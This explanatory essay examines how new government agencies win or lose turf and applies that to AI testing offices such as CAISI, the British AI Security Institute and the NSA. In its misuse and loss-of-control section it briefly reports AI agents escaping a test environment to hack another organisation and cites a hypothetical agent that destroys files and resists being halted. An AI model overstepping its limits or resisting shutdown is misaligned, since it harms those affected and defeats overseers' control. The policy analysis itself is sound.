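# How new security agencies acquire turf and what that means for AI risk

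## Turf, remits and the new AI offices

Since 2023 several governments have set up offices to test how dangerous frontier models, the most capable AI systems, are. In the United States more than one agency wanted the work. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of roughly 30 people in the Commerce Department, announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give it access to new models before release. A few days later it deleted the announcement at the White House's request, according to Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’*. Around the same time the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on computer security, proposed a testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies, according to Uren's *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (2026). The administration was also considering a plan for the Pentagon to test the models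 that public bodies use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

Government departments have long quarrelled over who gets which task. Political scientists and historians have studied who wins and what the winners then do with the task, mostly outside AI, in fields such as disaster relief and computer network defence. Their work matters for AI because the office that tests frontier models will largely decide which dangers the government looks for.

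### Turf and remit

An agency's remit is the set of tasks that a statute, an executive order or a minister's decision formally gives it. Its turf is the set of tasks that it treats as its own and that others accept as its own, whether or not the law assigns them to it. Suppose a city's by-laws make the parks department responsible for street trees, but road crews clear the fallen branches after every storm, residents ring the roads department about dead limbs, and the parks manager stopped objecting years ago. The trees are still in the parks department's remit, but they have become the roads department's turf. If the parks manager still objected, they would not yet be either department's turf.

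Remits are written down, and outsiders can look them up. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, for example, lists which agencies had to do what, and by when, under the executive order on frontier models that President Trump signed in June 2026. The deadlines included 2 July for a clearinghouse for software flaws and 1 August for a framework for early access to models. Nobody publishes such a list for turf, so an outsider has to infer it from who does the work, whom people call and who complains.

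The order put the Treasury in charge of forming the clearinghouse. By mid-June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross believed that the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that other officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Treasury had a remit that some neighbouring offices did not accept, and the order did little to protect what turf CAISI had.

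Autonomy is an agency's freedom to choose and carry out its tasks without interference from rivals or superiors. The political scientist James Q. Wilson saw the pursuit of turf as largely a pursuit of autonomy, but an office can have one without the other. Gold found that much of the AI industry regarded CAISI as the natural point of contact for testing, but the White House could still tell it to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies. CAISI's defenders answered that no other agency had the right staff. This is a claim to reputational uniqueness, the belief among those who matter to an agency that it does something useful that no other body can.

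A new office usually sits inside a larger department or agency, its host, which tends to control its money and publications. CAISI's host is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, which is part of the Commerce Department. Much of the 2026 quarrel was about which agency should be the host. Commerce officials argued that companies would stop volunteering their models if the intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would come to see safety testing as a weapon, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. National security officials replied that systems able to find and exploit software flaws on their own belonged with the intelligence agencies. Uren takes a middle position, that the work should draw on the intelligence agencies' expertise without being left entirely to them. All of them assumed that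 the host would shape the office, a large assumption that can be tested against the history of other agencies.

An agency can also report in practice to a body other than its formal host. In November 2026 two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre formally remained a division of the Commerce Department.

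### Drift and capture

Mission drift is a gradual change in what an office does, whether or not an outside body causes it. Regulatory capture occurs when an office comes to serve the firms it should be watching. "Mission capture" has no settled meaning in the literature, though related ideas include goal displacement and co-optation. Here it means the process by which an office's working aims become those of a stronger host, partner or client. A client is whoever uses the office's work, such as a military command. If the client is the industry the office inspects, the case counts as regulatory capture.

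Restaurant inspectors illustrate the difference between regulatory capture, mission capture and mission drift. Suppose a city employs inspectors to prevent food poisoning. If they pass dirty kitchens because they hope for jobs with a restaurant chain, that is regulatory capture. Suppose instead that the council moves them into the tourism department, whose director approves their budget and, to keep visitors happy, asks for extra checks along the seafront before each summer. If three years later they know every seafront kitchen well but have not inspected a school canteen in that time, that is mission capture. The seafront restaurants gained nothing from the change and may face stricter inspections than before. If the inspectors neglected the canteens only because they were a long drive away, that is mission drift, since no outside body caused it.

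The list of inspections looks much the same in every version where the canteens go unvisited. To tell capture from drift, one has to know who asked for the change and whose purposes it served, and for a government office that evidence is often in budgets and private meetings. The remedies also differ. A rule against taking jobs with restaurant chains would not get the canteens inspected, but a separate budget or a different host might.

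The term "mission capture" need not be an accusation, because the aim that takes over can be a respectable public one, such as tourism. A minister can bring mission capture about openly by rewriting an office's remit, but it can also happen without any change to the remit's wording.

The two kinds of capture are hardest to separate where the host's own job is to promote the industry. The Commerce Department exists to help American business, and CAISI has a duty to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, a mission page under CAISI's newest name. If CAISI went easy on AI companies, it might be following its host without any company having asked for a favour. People in the AI debate also use "regulatory capture" more narrowly, for rules that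 big companies shape to keep smaller rivals out. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) quotes the charter of a White House task force on AI, which seems to use the term in that sense when it warns against "regulatory capture that would stifle innovation and competition".

### Misuse and loss of control

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or lasting loss of human control over events. Its two main forms are misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people do with AI, for example in cyberattacks or to make weapons. Loss of control is harm that AI systems do when they act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and nobody can readily stop them. Most cases of either are small. Forging an invoice with AI is misuse, and a software agent that wipes a company's files and resists attempts to halt it is a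 small loss of control. An office can therefore work on AI misuse all year without working on catastrophic risk.

The quarrel in Washington began over misuse. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that its model Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly, mainly because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. The Next Web reported that Mythos had found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws. Existing agencies know roughly who is responsible for hacking, and a break-in is the same crime when AI helps commit it. Prosecutors, the NSA (the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian ones, therefore all have a claim. An AI-designed pathogen would concern a different set of agencies. Uren points out that biological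 and chemical weapons are outside the NSA's expertise and that no single agency could review models for everything.

CAISI leads a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, it brings together experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. Each of these agencies can point to work it already does and ask to handle the related AI risks.

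Loss of control has no comparable set of agencies claiming it. Gold recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a system of AI agents had escaped its test environment and hacked into another organisation, and that Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar incidents. The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone "who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". That wording assumes that a person used the AI to break in, but when a system escapes a test there may be no such person. Cyber defenders can repair the victim's network, but they have no authority inside the laboratory that the system came from. The closest precedents are probably the bodies that license nuclear reactors or investigate air crashes. The United States has no such body for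 AI, and the June order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Hardening networks only partly closes this gap. An AI system that breaks into a network uses the same kinds of flaw as a human intruder, so an agency that hardens networks guards against both. But hardening does not address why the system tried to break in, and it does little about AI systems that network owners have already let in. Those problems depend on how companies train and supervise their models, and most of the people who understand them work for the companies, though some have worked for the government. Gold quotes Paul Christiano, formerly CAISI's senior technical adviser, who estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. That is one informed person's guess, but it shows that CAISI has had senior staff who took loss of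 control seriously.

### The offices

Five offices, or parts of offices, matter most in what follows.

- CAISI: the Commerce Department founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, and it runs unclassified tests of AI models under voluntary agreements with the companies.
- AISI, the AI Security Institute: the British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside what is now its science and technology ministry, to test frontier models and research their risks.
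- The EU AI Office: the European Commission set it up within its own ranks in 2024 to oversee the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which makes it the only one of the five that works from a statute binding on developers.
- The NSA's part in model testing: the agency belongs to the Pentagon and dates from 1952, but the June 2026 order gave its director the decision on which models count as "covered frontier models", and so fall under the voluntary scheme for early access.
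- The Super Intelligence Force: President Trump announced it in October 2026 to coordinate federal work on AI, and it has no host department, since its leaders report to him and to the White House chief of staff, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On 29 September 2026 the president signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and by November CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The office did not grow when its name changed. ABC News put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and the British institute had three times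 the staff, according to Gold.

The NSA is a very different kind of agency, and its ambitions have grown with its remit. In August 2026 its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies had joined the voluntary scheme (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

### Two questions and the evidence on them

How governments will draw the remits of these offices and whether concern about catastrophic AI risk will survive inside them are separate questions. An office with a broad remit might spend its time on routine fraud and software flaws, while one with a narrow remit might keep a few people working on the worst cases. It is also harder to observe whether the concern survives. A phrase in a mission statement is weak evidence. Better evidence is how staff spend their time and whether the office has a record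 of reporting results that its host did not want to hear.

Theories of how agencies behave can predict what they will do and explain why, and seven predictions drawn from these theories can be checked against the other evidence. Studies that compare many agencies can show how common a pattern is, though seldom why it appeared in a particular office. Histories of disaster and cyber offices can show the steps by which an office gained or lost a task, but historians tend to pick dramatic cases. The founding texts of the AI offices show what governments were willing to write down at the time, and the offices' record up to December 2026 shows what they did under those texts. That record covers about three years and relies in places on anonymous officials. It is thinnest for the NSA, because the June order classifies the process of benchmarking models' cyber abilities.

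## Theories of why agencies seek some tasks and refuse others

Congress created 246 agencies between 1924 and 1973, according to a count in Ting (2002), *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies*. Over the same years it gave many new tasks to existing agencies, whose officials welcomed some and resisted others. Technical fit explains part of this, since a task involving warships suits the Navy. But fit can be hard to judge beforehand. In the 1930s, Ting notes, policymakers could not easily tell whether food and drug advertising belonged with the Food and Drug Administration or with the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. Fit also cannot explain why an agency would refuse funded work that it could do well.

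Four accounts start from what officials want. The economist William Niskanen put the budget first, and James Q. Wilson autonomy. Morton Halperin, a former defence official, put first the activity that an agency's leading group regards as its real business, and the political scientist Daniel Carpenter put reputation first. All four can explain why agencies fight over turf, but they disagree, mostly about the work agencies refuse.

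### Budgets

In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968) asked what the head of a public bureau maximises, as economists ask about firms. An official might care about salary, perquisites, reputation, power, patronage, or how easy the bureau is to manage or change. Niskanen argued that all of these rise with the bureau's total budget, so even an official who cared little about money and strongly wanted to do good would want the budget to grow. In the 1971 book that made the theory famous, he exempted ease of managing and ease of making changes from this claim.

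He also assumes that a bureau offers the legislature a whole programme for a whole budget, rather than selling its service by the unit, and that only the bureau knows what the programme costs. Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* describes the resulting strategy, in which the bureau finds the largest output whose cost is just below its value to the legislature, then exaggerates the cost of anything smaller.

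Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, restate the model in a form that suits a worked example. Suppose a bureau carries out Q inspections a year, which are worth 100Q − Q² to the legislature and cost 20Q + Q², both in thousands of dollars. An extra inspection then adds 100 − 2Q of benefit and 20 + 2Q of cost. The two are equal at Q = 20, the best output for the public, where the inspections are worth $1.6 million and cost $800,000, a net gain of $800,000.

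The bureau aims higher. The most that the legislature would pay is the full value of the inspections, which peaks at 2,500 when Q = 50. But 50 inspections cost 3,500, so the bureau could not deliver them. Instead it raises Q until the budget only just covers the cost:

100Q − Q² = 20Q + Q², so 80Q = 2Q², and Q = 40.

At 40 inspections the total benefit and the total cost are both 2,400, so the second twenty inspections lose exactly what the first twenty gained. For any benefit aQ − bQ² and cost cQ + dQ², the best output is (a − c)/[2(b + d)], and the bureau produces twice that, (a − c)/(b + d).

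This bureau carries out too many inspections, but an auditor would find no waste because every dollar is spent on them. Waste appears when inspections are cheaper. If the cost were 20Q + Q²/4, the bureau could carry out 50 inspections for 1,625, collect 2,500 and have 875 left over for surplus staff. Niskanen inferred that new bureaus would watch their costs closely, while older ones, and those facing a rapid rise in demand, would make little effort to do so. He also expected officials to spend a lot of time trying to increase demand by appealing to public need or military requirements.

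The weak point in Niskanen's model is its passive legislature, which reveals the most it would pay for each level of output and lets the bureau choose. Miller and Moe found this odd, since legislators make the final budget decisions. They kept Niskanen's curves and his budget-maximising official but had a committee of legislators buy output at a flat price per unit. With the numbers above, the outcome depends on which side must reveal its terms first. If the committee reveals how much it would buy at each price, the bureau sets a price of 50, the committee orders 25 inspections, and the bureau receives 1,250 for work that costs 1,125. If the bureau must first say how much it would deliver at each price, it does best by offering as much as each price will cover, which reveals its true average cost. The committee then orders 20 inspections at 40 each, the best outcome for the public. The same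 official therefore produces 40, 25 or 20 units, depending on how the legislature behaves. In *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, Conybeare objects on similar grounds that Niskanen's result requires a bureau able to charge the full value of each successive unit.

Niskanen argued that legislators who want a lot of a service tend to sit on the committee that oversees it, and that this committee puts a single yes-or-no proposal to the full house. Miller and Moe reply that appropriations committees were known for frugality, and that if Niskanen is right about committees, much of the blame for oversized government belongs to the legislature. According to the student notes *Niskanen bureaucrats and politicians*, Niskanen later changed his mind about what officials maximise and decided it was the discretionary budget, the difference between what the legislature grants and what the output costs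 to produce. The change matters for turf because officials would then gain little from money that their agency must pass straight on to somebody else.

Even the revised model needs a countable output, Q, and it is hard to say what Q would be for an office meant to prevent rare disasters. Wilson later sorted agencies by whether outsiders can observe their work and its results.

### Autonomy

Wilson (1989) wrote *Bureaucracy* partly to dispute the idea that agencies always want to grow. In the 1970s he was a consultant to the federal drug agency and an informal adviser to the director of the FBI, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Investigators*. In his 1978 book on the two agencies, he had already argued that their dominant motive was "the desire for autonomy, and not for large budgets, new powers, or additional employees" (quoted in Ellison (1995), *A conceptual framework for analyzing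 bureaucratic politics and autonomy*). Growth can reduce an agency's autonomy because, as Ellison points out, each new responsibility brings more legislators and interest groups to answer to.

*Bureaucracy* reduces the pursuit of autonomy to six rules for the head of an agency:

1. Seek out tasks that nobody else performs. An unclaimed task comes without a rival.
2. Fight organisations that try to perform your tasks. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 to 1972, opposed the Office of Strategic Services, the American spy service of the Second World War.
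3. Avoid tasks that differ much from those at the heart of the agency's mission. People who joined to do one job often do another one badly, and may lose their pride in the first.
4. Be wary of joint ventures. A partner shares the credit and may learn to do the work alone.
5. Avoid tasks that produce divided or hostile constituencies, meaning groups with a stake in the agency's work who can praise it or attack it before the legislature. An office that serves only farmers has an easier life than one that must also please shoppers.
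6. Avoid learned vulnerabilities, the kinds of trouble for which critics have attacked the agency before. A museum that once lost a borrowed painting may refuse loans for a generation.

The rules can conflict. If a task is unclaimed but far from everything the agency does, the first rule favours taking it and the third favours refusing it. An old agency will probably refuse. The third rule does little to constrain a new office, because its mission is not yet settled.

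Wilson's best-known case of refusal is Hoover, who kept the FBI out of drug enforcement. Reviewers of the book give different reasons. The policy consultant who blogs as davekasten reports that the FBI saw no way to "solve" drug trafficking as its agents could solve a kidnapping. A reader's review on Goodreads says Hoover feared that the work would corrupt his agents or blur the bureau's focus. Either reason fits a man guarding his autonomy, since unsolved cases and bribed agents both invite outside scrutiny. Yet Hoover did seek a larger part in foreign intelligence, though spying abroad was hardly closer to ordinary police work than drug cases were. During the war the FBI ran the Special Intelligence Service, which Webb, in *The FBI and Foreign Intelligence*, calls the first foreign-intelligence bureaucracy in American history, and afterwards Hoover tried and failed to expand the bureau's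 role in that work. The refusal of drug cases also owed a lot to Hoover himself, since in 1982, ten years after his death, the attorney general gave the FBI a share of responsibility for them.

The Social Security Administration struggled with disability payments more than it refused them. Its staff were proud of sending pensions to retired people and, according to davekasten, even cheered longer opening hours that helped pensioners. Disability payments required them to judge whether applicants were really unable to work, which put them at odds with some of the people they were there to help. The agency missed deadlines, morale collapsed and quarrels with Congress dragged on. The Goodreads reviewer adds that the agency tried to avoid the task because it thought itself badly organised for it. That attempt to avoid the task matters most for Wilson's argument, because an agency can do a new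 job badly without having resisted it.

In 1947 the Army supported the creation of a separate air force. According to the Goodreads reviewer, Wilson thinks the Army feared being swamped by its own subordinate. It had reason to, since the Army Air Forces had about 2.4 million people at their wartime peak. But Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a wider campaign, in which the War Department, the Army's parent, argued for both a separate air force and unified armed services. The Navy opposed both because it feared losing its own aircraft and perhaps the Marines. The Army gave up its airmen as part of a reorganisation it wanted anyway, so its motive is less clear than Hoover's.

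Large agencies can also refuse a task in practice while formally keeping it. Ting mentions the Navy's long neglect of sealift (shipping troops and supplies) and the Air Force's neglect of airlift. Each task suited its service's technical abilities and could have enlarged its budget. Neither service needed to ask for a change in its remit, because it could give the work too few ships, aircraft and ambitious officers.

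Ting doubts that Wilson has explained why agencies seek some tasks and refuse others. "Sense of mission" is no easier to identify in advance than technical fit. If a new task costs money, a well-informed legislature could pay for it, so the agency may really be objecting to the loss of slack, meaning spare money that nobody monitors. Fear of failure explains little until someone specifies how failure is punished. There are also counterexamples, such as the Forest Service, which succeeded at many dissimilar tasks.

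Part of the objection can be answered. Extra funding does not give a director more time or remove a new oversight committee, so a fully funded task can still reduce an agency's autonomy. To the charge that anything might count as the mission, Ellison suggests looking at an agency's critical tasks, the ones its front-line staff perform, which change slowly. After 1969 the Army Corps of Engineers adopted environmental goals, reorganised itself and let the public take part in its decisions, but it went on developing water projects much as before. Ellison also lists behaviour to look for when an agency's autonomy is under threat: avoiding control by elected officials, resisting predation by other agencies and avoiding unwanted functions. An observer who records the critical tasks first can then check whether the agency defends them.

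In Ting's own model, the legislature decides how to assign tasks. Legislators give two tasks to one agency when they want more effort on them than the agency would make on its own, because they can then reward it for succeeding at both. Otherwise they do better to give the tasks to separate agencies, so that neither can shift money towards the task it prefers. An agency's preferences therefore only partly explain its remit.

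### Essence

Halperin worked in the Pentagon and on the staff of the National Security Council in the 1960s. His *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) defines an agency's "organizational essence" as its dominant group's view of what its missions and capabilities should be. For the Air Force of his day that meant combat flying, above all bombing, and for the Army it meant ground combat.

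Halperin's theory predicts that leaders will fight hardest for the money and equipment that serve the essence, and resist anyone who would take it away. They will often be indifferent to other functions, and may even push out a growing one because it brings in people with different skills who could one day take over. The Army's willingness to let its airmen go fits this well. Wilson's rules are mainly about outsiders who might interfere, whereas Halperin's leaders also worry about which of their colleagues will eventually run the agency.

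Halperin allowed that leaders will still accept a function they do not care for if refusing would hurt their standing with senior officials, or if a rival would take it and use it to encroach on the agency's essence. In the 1950s the Air Force's leaders were pilots who preferred bombers to missiles, but they fought the Army for control of long-range missiles.

The obvious objection to this theory is that it is circular, because anyone applying it can classify a task as essential or marginal by whether the agency fights for it. The exception for fear of a rival makes the problem worse, because it can explain any fight over a marginal task. Some agencies also have several essences. The Navy's carrier pilots, submariners and surface officers have long disagreed about what the Navy is for.

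To avoid circular reasoning, analysts can identify an agency's essence before a dispute over a task begins, using evidence unrelated to the dispute. Promotions are probably the best evidence. If an air force's top generals are all bomber pilots, transport is marginal to it, whatever its recruiting posters show. When the top posts are split among factions, the theory gives no single forecast and is best not used.

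### Reputation

Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) examines how some American agencies came to make their own policy between the Civil War and the 1920s, when Congress gave up little power willingly. The Post Office was one of them. Its officials tried out rural free delivery in the 1890s and won support in both parties from farmers, moral reformers and businesses. Congress later let the department run a savings bank and carry parcels, despite opposition from bankers and private express companies. The Interior Department had no comparable network of supporters and gained much less freedom.

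Carpenter's later book on the FDA defines reputation as "beliefs about the unique or separable capacities, roles, and obligations" of an organisation, held by its audiences. An audience is anyone who watches the agency and can help or hurt it, such as legislators, professional bodies, regulated firms, journalists and the courts. Politicians hesitate to cut or overrule an agency that is seen as offering something no other agency can.

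The audiences rarely want the same thing. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists demanded that the FDA approve drugs faster, while others wanted it to remain the cautious agency whose reviewer Frances Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s. Because an agency in that position cannot satisfy everyone, the theory predicts that it will put most of its effort into work that an important audience notices and where failure would be visible.

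Thalidomide also shows why an office that exists to prevent harm can struggle to get credit for its work. The FDA earned credit because the drug had injured thousands of babies in countries that allowed it, so Americans could see what they had been spared. An office that averts a disaster everywhere at once has no such comparison.

Reputation is hard to measure apart from the power it is supposed to explain, because an agency that gets its way looks respected. Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon (2019) find that definitions and indicators of bureaucratic autonomy vary so much between studies that the result is confusion and little accumulation of findings. That criticism applies to Wilson as well as Carpenter. Part of Carpenter's answer is that the Post Office had its network of supporters before it had its powers. Another answer is to compare similar agencies that differ in what they stand to gain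 or lose, as Busuioc does with European police and border bodies in *Friend or Foe?*. Neither method yields a number for ranking agencies by reputation.

### Where the accounts disagree

According to davekasten, Wilson reports that the Agriculture Department tried to give away the food stamp programme, which made up two-thirds of its budget. This would make almost no sense under Niskanen's original theory, but it fits his revised one, because the money passes through the department to poor households and leaves officials little to spend as they like. Wilson could explain it by the department's constituency, since the people who depend on food stamps are not farmers. Halperin would say that the department's leaders thought its business was farming, and Carpenter that its most important audience gave it no credit for welfare. The case counts against Niskanen's original theory but is consistent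 with the others.

A better test is whether officials accept work outside their usual duties when it comes with money they could control. Drug enforcement would have brought the FBI more agents and equipment, but Hoover refused it. That is hard to explain with Niskanen's revised theory, though it was one director's decision.

Wilson and Halperin make different predictions about an agency whose central task becomes unpopular. Wilson's rule about hostile constituencies gives the agency's leaders a reason to drop the task, while Halperin expects them to keep it. Halperin looks right, since armies do not give up infantry because a war is going badly. Wilson's rule seems to apply mainly to tasks outside the core. Wilson also advises agencies to be suspicious of all joint work, but Busuioc, building on Carpenter, argues that officials cooperate when it helps their standing. That at least explains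 why some agencies cooperate for years without an order from above.

### Predictions 1 to 4

The accounts yield four predictions about new offices and their neighbours.

1. A new office first claims work that nobody else does. Wilson's reason is that unclaimed work has no rival attached, and Carpenter's is that it offers the quickest route to a unique reputation. For an AI office, "nobody else" should mean no other public body, since the companies test their own models. The prediction fails if the office spends its first year or two repeating what an older agency already does. On the budget account, there is nothing to stop an office from doing that, provided somebody pays.

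2. Established agencies fight for what touches their core task and give up what is marginal. This is mostly Halperin, with support from Wilson's third rule. The NSA should therefore press hard to test how well AI models can hack, which is close to its core work, and put up little fight over tests of whether a model would resist being shut down. Halperin's exception, taking a marginal task to keep a rival out, could excuse almost any result. It should count only where a rival was already bidding for the task.

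3. An office sheds tasks that bring divided or hostile constituencies. The remit may not change at all. More often staff leave and nobody replaces them, or a series of reports stops. If a minister orders the office to drop the task, that is no support for the prediction, because the office did not choose. An AI office that depends on companies to volunteer their models has a particular reason to avoid work that embarrasses them.

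4. Agencies cooperate where both gain reputation and neither loses its uniqueness. Busuioc separates this kind of cooperation from the kind that would make a partner's special role look dispensable, which officials resist, and from joint work so far from their core that it earns them nothing, which they neglect. A technical office with access to companies' models and an intelligence agency with secret knowledge of attackers should therefore work together well at first. If the intelligence agency gets the models directly, the technical office has less to offer, and cooperation should sour.

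## Theories of how founding politics and the description of a threat set a remit

Niskanen, Wilson, Halperin and Carpenter mostly describe officials who already run an agency. But by the time a new agency's director arrives, legislators, presidents and rival departments have usually settled much of its remit, often for reasons that have little to do with getting the work done. How people describe a danger also affects who handles it. For example, a mass poisoning that the police call sabotage goes to different people from one that doctors call an accident.

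### Opponents at the drafting table

In a 1989 essay, the political scientist Terry Moe argued that American agencies work badly partly because their opponents help to design them. An agency's backers often have to accept this because a bill must get through committees, two chambers and a president, and opponents who cannot stop it can still trade their consent for concessions. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on the essay, lists what they ask for: chances to give evidence, appeal and delay, a say for politicians over the staff, and a requirement that the agency back its decisions with "objective" assessments of the consequences. These demands are awkward to vote against because they sound like good government.

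One of Moe's cases is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Unions had pressed for a federal body to make workplaces safer. Business groups could not prevent it in 1970, but they did get the work divided. The Labor Department wrote and enforced the rules, a research institute in the health department studied the hazards, and a separate commission heard employers' appeals. The officials who wrote the rules therefore relied on one outside body for the science and could lose appeals before another.

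The unions also made the agency clumsier by having the law compel it to act in set ways, because they expected hostile administrations in future. Moe thinks this is typical. Supporters of an agency know they will eventually lose an election, so they protect it with detailed rules, few political appointees and a safe place in the government, even where looser arrangements would work better. Presidents want agencies they can control, so they add their own layer of structure.

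Moe also holds that the choices made at the beginning usually last longest, and his *Power and Political Institutions* (2005) explains why. Creating an agency by law takes a coalition strong enough to get the bill past every point where someone could block it, but the agency can then survive with only enough supporters to block any bill against it, and they need not be the people who founded it. An office that exists by a minister's decision or a president's order lacks this protection because nobody needs a new law to change it.

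### Procedures that outlast the founders

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argue in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989) that founders often cannot control an agency by giving it a broad remit and punishing it when it strays, even if legislators see everything it does.

Suppose the president, the House and the Senate must all agree on how strict a pollution rule should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. The president wants 4, the House 6 and the Senate 8, and each is unhappier the further the rule is from that number. There is no rule now, which counts as 0, so all three gain from a law that sets the level at 6. The agency then enforces 5. The House and the Senate want to restore 6, but the president prefers 5 and vetoes the correction. If the agency had enforced 7, the Senate would have blocked the correction. The agency can enforce any level from 4 to 8 without being corrected, because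 at least one of the three likes that level at least as well as 6. If it enforces only 3, all three want a correction, but the president will accept nothing above 5, so they cannot restore 6.

The result assumes that the players meet only once, and McCubbins and colleagues accept that repeated dealings are more complicated. They also point out that the president has other tools, such as dismissing the head of an agency, which gives Congress more reason to care about procedure.

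On this account, the founders have to act before the agency does. If they know exactly what they want, they can write it into the law. If the subject is too technical or changes too fast, they can still decide whom the agency must listen to. American law, for example, requires drug companies to prove a medicine safe before they sell it, while for most chemicals the government at the time had to prove danger. An official who is unsure therefore leans towards caution with drugs and towards the manufacturer with chemicals, whatever the official personally thinks. Procedures also slow an agency down. If it must announce a proposal, take comments and hold hearings, the groups that supported the founding law have time to complain to their legislators. McCubbins and colleagues call such complaints fire alarms, and they take much less of a legislator's effort than regular inspection.

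The political pressures an agency faces day to day should therefore mirror the politics of its founding. Groups that had a voice at the founding keep one, the favoured groups have the advantage, and policy shifts when those groups change their minds, without a new law.

The main case is air pollution. In 1970 Congress moved the task from the Public Health Service to the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and left the agency fairly free in how it made rules. The courts then interpreted the law as requiring the EPA to protect air that was already clean. The founding coalition had not foreseen this duty and could no longer undo it. In 1977 Congress instead changed the procedures, requiring the EPA to keep a fuller written record and explain its reasons more clearly.

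Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, is a contrary case. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Balla, 1998) examined how the agency in charge handled public comments on a reform of doctors' fees. The comment procedure should have favoured the reform's intended beneficiaries, but the agency responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall. The procedure therefore did not tilt the agency in the direction its founders would have chosen, though Congress may still have had influence.

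Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, identifies a more general problem that also applies to Moe's argument. Founders restrict an agency because they fear losing the next election, but whoever wins that election can pass a law removing the restrictions. Lewis cites his own earlier finding that close to 60 per cent of the American agencies created since 1946 no longer exist. He argues that insulation from the president does help an agency survive, but that this is because insulated agencies tend to produce policy that Congress can accept. They can still be abolished. In 1938 Senator Harry Truman wanted the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the waterways so that transport would be "no political football", but Congress abolished the commission in 1995.

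Statutes probably protect an agency less in Britain than in the United States. Lewis notes that parliamentary governments can pass laws much more easily, and that politicians there make policies last by other means, such as spreading the benefits widely and organising the people who gain from them. A well-organised group of users may therefore protect an office like AISI better than an act of parliament would.

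### Agencies without a lobby

Moe's theory depends on interest groups, but few of them care how a government organizes its intelligence agencies. Of the 25,189 groups in a 2008 directory of American associations, 1,101 were concerned with foreign policy of any kind, according to Zegart's *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2011). Legislators also have little to gain from working on intelligence, because the details are secret and no district depends on it as Iowa depends on farming. A House committee concluded in 1996 that intelligence had "no natural advocates in the public at large".

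In *Flawed by Design*, the political scientist Amy Zegart infers that presidents and rival agencies do most to shape new national security agencies. Her later book, *Spying Blind* (2007), explains why the rivals care so much. The EPA has no reason to think about the design of the Social Security Administration, but diplomats, soldiers and spies constantly need one another's cooperation, so each sees another's gain in power as a loss. The rivals also have expertise, and they remain after presidents leave.

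*Flawed by Design* tests this on three bodies that grew out of the reorganisation of the late 1940s:

- **The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).** President Truman wanted a body that could pull intelligence together. The Navy, War, State and Justice departments all had intelligence services of their own to protect, and the CIA emerged without the legal authority to do the job.
- **The Joint Chiefs of Staff.** This committee of the heads of the armed services was supposed to give joint military advice. The Navy, which feared domination by the others, kept it weak.
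- **The National Security Council (NSC).** The president's forum for foreign and military policy was a by-product of the compromise over merging the armed services, and nobody expected much of it.

Only the NSC overcame its defective design early. Presidents found that loopholes in the 1947 act let them build up its staff, and they used that staff to run foreign policy from the White House. The Joint Chiefs kept their defective design for nearly forty years, and Zegart thinks the CIA's analysts never overcame theirs.

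Later reforms give critics a good objection, because legislators who had supposedly lost interest imposed large changes on agencies that did not want them. In 1986 Congress passed the Goldwater–Nichols Act over resistance from the Pentagon's leaders and made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs the president's principal military adviser. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it created the Department of Homeland Security and the post of Director of National Intelligence. Zegart herself describes Congress as instrumental in many of the reforms after 2001, and the Hoover Institution's *American Spies Are Fighting the Last War, Again* credits the rebuilt intelligence agencies with striking successes, including the operation against Osama bin Laden.

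Agencies sometimes change without outside pressure, too. In the 1980s the CIA formed a counterterrorism centre that mixed officers from different branches. An article in Responsible Statecraft (2021) argues that this disproved the common view that only outsiders can overcome bureaucratic resistance.

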